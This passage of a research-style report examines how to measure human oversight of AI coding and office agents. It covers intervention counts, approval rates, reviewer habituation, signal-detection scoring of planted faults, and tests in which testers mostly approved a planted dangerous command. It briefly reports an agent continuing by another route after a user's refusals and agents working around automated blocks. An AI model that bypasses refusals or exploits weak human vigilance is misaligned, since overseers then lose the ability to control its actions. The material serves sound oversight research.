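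Researchers can also follow code after a project has accepted it, which gives faults more time to show. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests for at least five months. Weighting each pull request equally, they found that developers changed agent-written lines at 0.83 times the rate of human-written lines in the same projects. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they weighted every line equally.

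An invented example shows why weighting matters. A project has 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, all of which a developer reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. Developers therefore changed 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), repeated the comparison in 88 ways. For agents that developers direct closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, people nearly always changed the agent's code later than human code, whichever method the researchers used. For Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer, the result depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as an independent observation, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when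 the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret as a sign of appropriate reliance. Developers change good code when they add features, and in *Will It Survive?* only about a third of the changes to agent-written code were bug fixes. Code may go unchanged because it is correct, but also because nobody uses it or understands it well enough to change it.

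## Counting approvals, interruptions and corrections

A log of the user's actions while the agent worked is more direct evidence of checking than the amount of the agent's code that survived. The software that runs an agent can record each time the user approves or refuses an action, interrupts, sends a correction or takes over, along with the time between these events. Collecting these counts takes little effort and doesn't disturb the user.

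Clicks are easier to count than messages. If the invoice worker clicks "refuse", the log contains a refusal. If she types "that's the wrong supplier", someone has to classify the message, and researchers use different categories. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, uses a language model to sort objections into corrections, rejections, interruptions and redirections. In a redirection, the user changes the approach because of what the agent did. Baumann and colleagues count redirections as corrections and put reports that something is broken in a separate category. Correction rates from the two schemes therefore can't be compared.

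Messages are also easy to misread. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, gives the example of a user who asks for a login page with a "remember me" option, gets it, and then asks for automatic login instead. The agent did what it was told and the user had a new idea, though the second request looks like a correction. But a user who pastes an error message without comment is reporting that the agent's code failed.

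Users interrupt agents for different reasons, so a count of interruptions can mislead. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Counts of refusals can also mislead, because a refusal may not prevent anything. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals.

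### Per action, turn, session or hour

To compare users, an analyst has to divide the number of interventions by the amount of work the agent did. The usual units are actions (single uses of a tool), turns (everything the agent does after a user's message until it stops), sessions (whole conversations) and hours of agent work. In this invented log, the invoice worker and her colleague each use an agent for a month.

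| | Worker | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 8 | 6 |
| Actions | 400 | 600 |
| Turns | 80 | 40 |
| Sessions | 20 | 10 |
| Hours of agent work | 4 | 6 |
| Interventions per 100 actions | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Interventions per 100 turns | 10 | 15 |
| Interventions per session | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Interventions per hour | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The worker intervenes twice as often as her colleague per action and per hour, but only two-thirds as often per turn and per session. The ranking reverses because the colleague gives her agent bigger jobs. The colleague's agent takes 15 actions per turn and the worker's takes five, so more can go wrong in each of the colleague's turns.

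Real users also differ in how many actions each message sets off. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which typically had about four turns. A message set off about five actions if the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 12 if they seemed to be an expert. If an expert and a novice objected to the same share of actions, the expert would therefore have a much higher rate of objections per turn.

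The best denominator depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how much attention an agent requires would count interventions per hour. Someone studying permission prompts, the messages that ask a user to allow an action, would count refusals per prompt. An analyst who wants to know how many sessions had problems would count those with at least one intervention, so that a session with 20 interventions counts only once.

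Cursor, which makes a coding tool, publishes figures with two of these denominators. The tool automatically checks actions that existing rules don't settle. This check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the tool interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Blocks and interruptions are different events, because the agent can often work around a block without asking the user.

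None of these denominators shows how many interventions the work needed. If eight of the worker's 400 actions were faulty and she stopped exactly those, her oversight was perfect. If 80 were faulty, she missed at least 72.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. At the time, the program asked users to approve each action by default. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which removes these requests. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

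These trends seem to conflict, since the first suggests less oversight and the second suggests more. Anthropic attributes both trends to experienced users supervising differently. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and so rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run can stop a bad action only by interrupting.

Suppose the invoice agent takes 100 actions and the worker objects to three of them. If she approves actions one at a time, the log shows 97 approvals, three refusals and no interruptions. If she turns on auto-approval and watches, it shows no approvals, no refusals and three interruptions. When she switches from the first method to the second, an analyst could wrongly conclude that she has stopped supervising, by counting only approvals, or that she has just started, by counting only interruptions. Adding refusals and interruptions gives her three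 objections in both cases.

The two methods still aren't equally safe. A refusal stops an action before it happens, but an interruption may come after the agent has done something it can't undo, such as emailing a supplier.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but longer turns could produce the same rise. If new users' turns had five actions and experienced users' had 12, as with the novices and experts in Anthropic's later study, experienced users would interrupt slightly less often per action, at 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions compared with 1 for new users. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is different from experience with Claude Code, but it shows that the rate per turn can rise without anyone watching more closely. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

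Both trends are also averages over many people, so they could appear even if some experienced users turned on auto-approval and walked away while others watched and interrupted more than before. Separate interruption rates for auto-approved sessions would show whether the people who stopped approving were the ones who started interrupting. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

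The study also measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as new users arrived. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that better models weren't the only cause. But users may be supervising the agent throughout a long turn, and a faster model would shorten turns even if people supervised it in the same way.

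Sometimes the agent stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Each question lets the user steer the agent without interrupting, so an agent that asks more questions may be interrupted less, even if its user is just as involved. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Like a count of interruptions, a count of questions doesn't show how many the task needed.

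### 97% of prompts approved, 39% of plans rejected

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The company was explaining why an automatic check would replace most prompts for many customers, and it argued that such a high approval rate suggests many people click without reading.

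Some people approve agents' requests with little or no review. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% said they approve requests by default and 33.6% said they skim them. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and careful readers would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were sound.

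An approval rate doesn't show how many faulty actions users catch. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30, for an approval rate of 97%. If 30 of the actions were faulty, users may have caught all of them, or none if they refused only sound ones. If 100 were faulty, they caught at most 30%. If only five were faulty, at least 25 refusals were false alarms, and the users were too suspicious. Researchers can measure how many faulty actions users catch by planting some among the prompts, as Anthropic did in an experiment covered in the next section.

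The approval rate also depends on which prompts people see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of prompts by 84% by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. If the sandbox removed 840 of the 1,000 prompts above, and users would have approved all 840, they would see 160 prompts and refuse 30. The approval rate would fall from 97% to 81% even though users judged every action the same way.

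Users also remove prompts themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% have used a setting that bypasses permission or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. The 97% approval rate excludes actions that run this way, although letting them run without a prompt shows far more reliance than approving them one by one. These habits also make changes over time hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate for Claude Code of 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that agents got better, users got more tired, or the mix of prompts changed.

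The gap between the 3% of prompts and the 39% of plans that users objected to is weak evidence that people think harder about plans, because a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject it over any one of them. If users objected to 3% of decisions, the same share as for prompts, and a plan contained 16 independent decisions, they would object to something in 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real plans vary in length and their parts aren't independent, but the calculation illustrates how the same readiness to object could produce both rates. Users do have more information when they review a plan, since it describes what the agent is going to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* notes that most prompts in commercial tools show only a single line of raw command.

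Rejecting a plan may not mean that anything was wrong with it. A user who sends back two drafts with suggestions and accepts the third has rejected two-thirds of the plans. The user may have been too fussy, or may have been using the planning stage as intended. We would need to know whether the first draft would have served the user just as well before calling this under-reliance.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

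Similar counts exist for decisions about whether to accept finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public projects. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
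|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people who have approved many harmless changes stop looking closely at new ones. Comments fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments (a rank correlation of −0.556). The researchers argue that if people had simply learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more code but inspected it just as thoroughly. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, either. In January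 2025, they approved agents' code less often than human code in the same projects (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved it about ten percentage points more often.

The reviewers may have learned that the agents were good, or the agents may have improved. The drop in comments doesn't rule out either explanation, because comments mostly record problems that a reviewer found. A reviewer who reads every line as carefully as before will comment less if there are fewer problems. The correlation is also partly built in, because someone who approves a change usually has few objections to write down.

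The median wait between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in a queue, so it doesn't show whether reviewers spent more or less time reading. The researchers also found that approval was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents as the explanation. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

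The deciding measurement is how much of the code was sound at each stage, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge they lack. Suppose, for simplicity, that 60 of every 100 submissions are sound throughout, and treat any review that doesn't approve as a rejection. Approval could rise from 28% to 42% in either of these ways:

| | Sound code approved | Faulty code approved | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faulty share of approved code |
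|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 25 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 93% | 58% | 11% |
| Later, if reviewers stopped looking | 30 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 70% | 50% | 29% |
| Later, if reviewers learned what to trust | 39 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 93% | 35% | 7% |

Approval could also have risen because the agents improved and more of the code was sound, even if the catch rate and the false alarm rate stayed the same.

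The last column is the easiest to measure because it requires following only the code that reviewers approved. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took a similar approach with accepted code from the same collection of pull requests and roughly the same months. They looked for later changes that repaired a fault in the original, using human judgments and a language model to confirm each match. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' accepted pull requests needed such a fix. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects over the same period.

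That makes it harder to argue that reviewers had good reason to approve agents' code more readily than people's. But the fixes are not broken down by reviewer experience. If the code reviewers approved once experienced needed more fixes than the code they approved as beginners, that would favour habituation, while the same number or fewer would make it more plausible that they had good reason.

Fixes are also only one measure of soundness, and other measures can rank agents differently. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found fixes after 5.5% of accepted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent and 3.7% of those from Devin. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reversed accepted changes from Codex within 90 days about half as often as those from humans, and changes from Devin about 1.3 times as often as those from humans. The choice of denominator affects comparisons too. *Beyond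 Bug Fixes* (2026) found that most of the differences in quality problems between five agents' accepted bug fixes disappeared when it divided the number of problems by the amount of code changed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The company's records cover both the reviews and what happened afterwards. As the volume grew, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. The share of pull requests approved without comment stayed at about 50%, but the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

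Reversals and follow-up fixes should have increased if reviewers had been letting through many more faults. But the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and there was no clear rise in fixes. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about how well people reviewed the code, because the share of pull requests checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%, and these checks may have caught faults that people missed. The researchers add that their measures overlook faults that nobody has reversed or repaired.

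### What the counts leave out

From August to December 2025, average interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that people were giving the agent more autonomy and needed to intervene less. The rise in success makes this conclusion more convincing, but the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention count covers all sessions. Interventions can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability or the user's attention.

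One reason is that people set limits beforehand. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers put a lot of work into this, and one called the agent's file of standing instructions "the most important asset". If the invoice worker forbids her agent to change purchase orders, it never asks to, and she has nothing to refuse. A coworker with no such rule might refuse five such requests in a month. The log would show five interventions for the coworker and none for the invoice worker, although the invoice worker exercised more control.

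Planning with the agent has a similar effect. Developers in the same study split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, and one sometimes wrote the crucial code for the agent to build on. This leaves fewer decisions for the agent to get wrong. A log might record the conversation, but counting interruptions wouldn't distinguish a well-planned session from one in which the user didn't care what happened.

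When people read what an agent writes and don't object, they leave no intervention to count. One developer described "eyeballing" the agent's account of its reasoning to check that its work matched. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information.

Many people save their checking for the end. Another developer, working on code that other teams depended on, told Dhanorkar's team, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others relied on passing tests or, in unfamiliar areas, on the agent's own claims. All of them could have interrupted the agent equally rarely while it worked. A developer who finds problems in the final review may fix the code by hand in another program, and the agent's log won't record the correction.

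Even interventions during the work can be hard to recognise afterwards. One developer found that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, so they would stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. The log might show this as one interruption and two sessions, the second without any intervention.

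## Testing whether users catch the agent's faults

A count of interventions is easier to interpret if the analyst knows which of the agent's steps needed one. Researchers can therefore plant faulty steps among steps they know to be sound, and record which ones the user stops. To test the invoice worker, for example, a researcher could change one supplier's bank details in the payment file and leave the other 299 payments unchanged.

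Each step then has one of four results.

| | The step is faulty | The step is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The user stops or repairs it | Catch | False alarm |
| The user lets it pass | Miss | Correct pass |

### Why the user who catches more may be the worse judge

Suppose two users, again called A and B, each supervise an agent for 100 steps, 10 of which are faulty. User A stops the agent at 40 steps and catches 8 of the faults. User B stops it at 6 steps and catches 5.

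| Measure | Formula | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | catches ÷ faulty steps | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ sound steps | 32/90 = 0.36 | 1/90 = 0.01 |
| Precision | catches ÷ all stops | 8/40 = 0.20 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate) | 0.84 + 0.37 = 1.21 | 0.00 + 2.29 = 2.29 |
| Bias (c) | −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] | −0.24 | 1.14 |

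User A has the higher catch rate, but stopping 40 steps at random would catch about four of the faults. User B caught five, while stopping six steps at random would probably catch one or none.

Sensitivity and bias come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. It assumes that every step gives the user some impression that something is wrong, and that the user stops a step when this impression passes a threshold. Faulty steps give a stronger impression on average, but some sound steps seem more suspicious than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound steps, measured in standard deviations. A user with a d′ of 0 cannot tell faulty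 steps from sound ones. Bias describes where the user sets the threshold. It is negative for users who tend to stop steps and positive for users who tend to let them pass.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.80) is 0.84 because 80% of the area under the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, so analysts adjust them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) replaced a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases used to calculate the rate. If B had raised no false alarms, B's false-alarm rate would be adjusted to 1/180 and B's d′ would be 2.54.

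Reviewers can have the same catch rate as B and still be much poorer judges. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 programmers on AI-written assertions, half of which were incorrect. Assertions are short lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions but also 26.1% of the correct ones. Their d′, calculated from these averages, is only about 0.6.

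For one function in that study, 82.4% of participants rejected the incorrect assertion and 81.8% rejected the correct one. A test with only the incorrect assertion would have produced a high catch rate, even though participants could not tell the two apart. On average, only about 14 people judged each version of a function, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

Precision matters most to whoever deals with the stops, such as a manager who looks into every payment the worker holds. Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If one step in 100 were faulty and both users kept the same catch and false-alarm rates, A's precision would fall from 20% to 2% and B's from 83% to 31%.

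Ten faults are also too few to compare two people's catch rates. B caught 5 of 10, so B's long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. A's plausible range is 49% to 94%. Estimating a catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 faults.

### What a miss and a needless stop cost

User B is better at telling faulty steps from sound ones, but A may still be the better supervisor. A misses 2 faults and raises 32 false alarms, while B misses 5 faults and raises 1 false alarm. If a false alarm costs £5 of someone's time and a missed fault costs £20, A's errors cost £200 and B's cost £105. If a missed fault costs £200 instead, A's errors cost £560 and B's cost £1,005. Their errors cost the same when a missed fault costs about ten times as much as a false alarm.

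If misses do serious harm, B can improve just by stopping more steps. According to the theory, someone with B's sensitivity could catch 8 of the 10 faults with about 7 false alarms, compared with A's 32. A can reduce false alarms only by missing more faults, unless A gets better information about each step or more practice at judging steps.

### When it is unclear what counts as a catch

This scoring is straightforward when users approve or refuse one step at a time, but harder when they comment on finished work. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers looked for 36 planted errors in a research paper that an AI agent had written. Matching their free-text comments to the errors required a rubric. Users may also point out a real error that nobody planted, and counting it as a false alarm would wrongly lower their score.

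Another approach is to judge an intervention by what would have happened without it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this by replaying an agent's work in a simulated office. The supervisors are AI models, which can intervene once before an action that the agent cannot undo. The test penalizes supervisors for intervening when the agent would have succeeded and for letting the agent make a mistake. This approach would suit workflows where a later step repairs an earlier fault, but real work, such as a month of invoices, cannot be replayed.

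### Wrong code that passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, tested 36 programmers with a coding agent. Each had six short Python tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or adding up members' charges. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read or edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and they were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

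Each participant did two tasks of each type:

- **Correct code** met the requirements and passed the checks.
- **A silent defect** made the code wrong in a way that the checks did not detect.
- **A visible failure** made the code fail the checks, with a comment that revealed the problem.

In the task about members' charges, for example, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero.

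Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, a catch rate of 39%. One of the planned 72 tasks had no usable result. The visible failures were a much easier test because participants could not finish until their code passed the checks.

The study divides oversight into three kinds and measures each separately.

| Kind of oversight | What it means | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
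| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work | Ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural | What people visibly do to get evidence beyond the agent's first output | Reading code, rereading the requirements, running the code, adding tests, questioning the agent |
| Effective | Whether their evaluation found and fixed the planted defect | Resolved or not resolved |

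Participants were often confident in their work even when they had left a defect in it. They failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study also rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

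Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for the others. But they were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves higher did not spend more time or run more tests. Participants also gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. In 23 tasks these extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 tasks, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways, for a total of 28. Measuring oversight by whether people did extra checks would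 therefore have given a rate of 92%, although the defect was fixed in 39% of tasks.

Time on task was a better indicator of whether participants resolved the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. When they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

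Participants who found the defect then had to fix it, which may explain some of the extra time. Kaufman and Murali's experiment avoids this problem because their programmers only had to judge the assertions. They took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Finding a fault therefore seems to take longer than overlooking it, even when nobody has to fix it.

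After the first three tasks, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their solutions had done, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They may have become better at finding defects, or just more suspicious of everything. The paper does not report how often participants changed code that was already correct, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate or d′ to separate these explanations. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but more of their checks addressed the task's particular risks, which suggests they did get somewhat better at finding defects.

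### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic ran a larger and simpler test, which it reported in the same August 2026 article as the 97% approval rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

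Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the dangerous command. With a sample this large, random variation would move that figure by only about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A catch rate can fall for two reasons, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. If people get worse at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones, they catch fewer dangers and raise more false alarms. If they become more reluctant to object to anything, catches and false alarms both fall. A lower catch rate is therefore not enough to show that attention has faded.

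Suppose, for illustration, that testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in a session. If they refused only 0.5% later on, their d′ would have stayed at about 0.9, and the whole fall would be due to reluctance to refuse. If they still refused 3%, their d′ would have dropped from 0.9 to 0.2, and they could barely have told dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate, so either is possible.

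Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result would be the same whether everyone noticed about one danger in seven or 143 people noticed every danger and the other 910 noticed none. In the first case a company might change the prompts for everyone, and in the second it might let only the careful people approve risky actions. The comparison between early and late prompts also compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

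The testers were not working on their own projects. Someone who would never let an agent delete their own files might approve the same command in a test environment, where they have nothing to lose. The catch rate may therefore be higher than 13.6% when people work on their own projects, although the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew it was an evaluation.

Anthropic published the low human catch rate to support its switch from prompts to automatic checks. The figure could still be right, but Anthropic's interest in the result is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, measuring the false alarm rate and showing each person several dangerous prompts.

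### Faults that come too often

Researchers would need 50,000 invoices, nearly 14 years of the worker's invoices, to plant 100 faults at the invoice agent's usual rate of 2 mismatches in 1,000. Experiments therefore make faults much more common than they are in practice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's first attempt was wrong in four tasks out of six.

This probably makes people look more vigilant than they are. Psychologists have often found that people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's team in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

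Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in bias of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects. If the same pattern holds for supervising agents, d′ from an experiment should carry over to everyday work better than a catch rate does. Nobody has shown that this pattern holds for agents, though, and searching an image is quite different from reading a payment file.

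Some of this reluctance is sensible. In signal detection theory, the bias *c* that minimises the expected loss from errors is ln(β)/d′, where β is the number of sound steps per faulty step, multiplied by the loss from a needless stop and divided by the loss from a miss. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the theory to model people who work with automated classifiers.

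Suppose a user has B's sensitivity, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless stop. If one step in 10 is faulty, as in the experiment, β is 9/20, and at the best threshold the user catches 93% of faults and stops 21% of sound steps. If 2 steps in 1,000 are faulty, as in everyday work, β is 499/20, and at the best threshold the user catches 40% of faults and stops 0.5% of sound steps. A supervisor who always used the best threshold would therefore catch less than half as large a share of faults in everyday work as in the experiment, without being any less skilled or careful.

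Planting faults can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. In one condition, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and pointed out each extra T after the student answered. With these extra displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the extra Ts worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find similar targets. A worker who keeps finding planted errors in bank details might therefore check bank details more closely but still overlook duplicate invoices.

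*Looks Fine to Me* provides weak evidence of the same effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A fault may therefore make people more alert briefly, but those 11 tasks came from only six people.

### Faults that are too easy, too hard or expected

A catch rate depends on the faults as well as on the people looking for them. One of 12 participants resolved a silent defect in which the agent's code merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped, while 9 of 12 resolved the defect involving ignored refunds. The study's 39% catch rate is an average over six defects the researchers chose, and a different six could have given a very different figure.

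Researchers can use an agent's real mistakes instead of inventing faults. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge answers that an agent had produced, half of them wrong. People were right 73% of the time with the agent's usual display and 77% of the time with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose only because the number of correct answers they rejected fell from two to none. With the new display, their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

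Mistakes the agent really made are as hard to spot as those users would normally face, but selecting them so that half the answers are wrong still makes them too common. Researchers also have to find the mistakes first, and if they miss the subtlest ones, they will mark users as correct for accepting them.

Even a planted fault may not be a fault for every user. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. The developer conceded that several prompts were ambiguous. For instance, a command that displays a settings file exposes passwords only if the user keeps them in that file, so approving it could be either careless or correct.

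The game also illustrates how people can catch more threats when they expect them. Its players, who knew that spotting threats was the point, caught about two-thirds of them, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, who thought they were in a coding study. The comparison is rough because the commands were different and the figures come from a company blog.

Participants can also become suspicious during an experiment. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* failed a task in the first round, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", and checked more thoroughly in the second. Measuring the false alarm rate helps reveal such suspicion, because someone who expects a trap will probably also object to more of the correct steps.

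### Planting faults in live work

A company could avoid many of these problems by planting occasional faults in its employees' normal work. Airport security already works this way in many countries. Becker and colleagues explain that software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and that screeners learn the threat was fake as soon as they spot it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

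A planted wrong payment can do harm if the worker misses it, unlike a fake gun in an X-ray. The company would need a second control that stops every planted fault before it takes effect, or it could change only what appears on her screen, as Anthropic did with its testers. Planted faults can cause trouble even when the worker catches them. She might phone a supplier about bank details that never changed, rewrite the agent's instructions to prevent a mistake it didn't make, or stop delegating work that the agent does well. Telling her promptly that the fault was planted would prevent most of this.

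Secret tests also deceive employees. The company could instead announce that it sometimes plants faults, without saying when. This would probably make people more watchful, which would spoil a study of their normal behavior. But if the testing is permanent, that watchfulness becomes part of their normal behavior.

Employees have good reason to worry about how their managers will use the scores. If the company plants ten faults a year and a worker catches five, her long-run catch rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%, which is too uncertain to justify disciplining her. Results for a whole department would be more reliable and less threatening.

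If the aim is to catch more faults rather than measure how many are caught, adding a second reviewer may work at least as well as planting known faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

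## The agent's reliability on a task and what users expect of it

Planted faults measure how many of an agent's mistakes a user catches, but not how many mistakes the agent makes. Users need to know how often the agent makes mistakes when they decide whether to delegate a task, as does anyone judging that decision by the expected-value standard.

Task reliability is the probability that a given agent completes a given kind of task successfully under stated conditions. These conditions include the model version, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and how much help a person gives it. If the invoice worker corrects the agent twice during a trial run, the result reflects the work of both.

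### What counts as a success

Testers have to define success before the agent's first run. A useful definition requires a correct outcome, no unwanted side effects, and behavior the user would accept.

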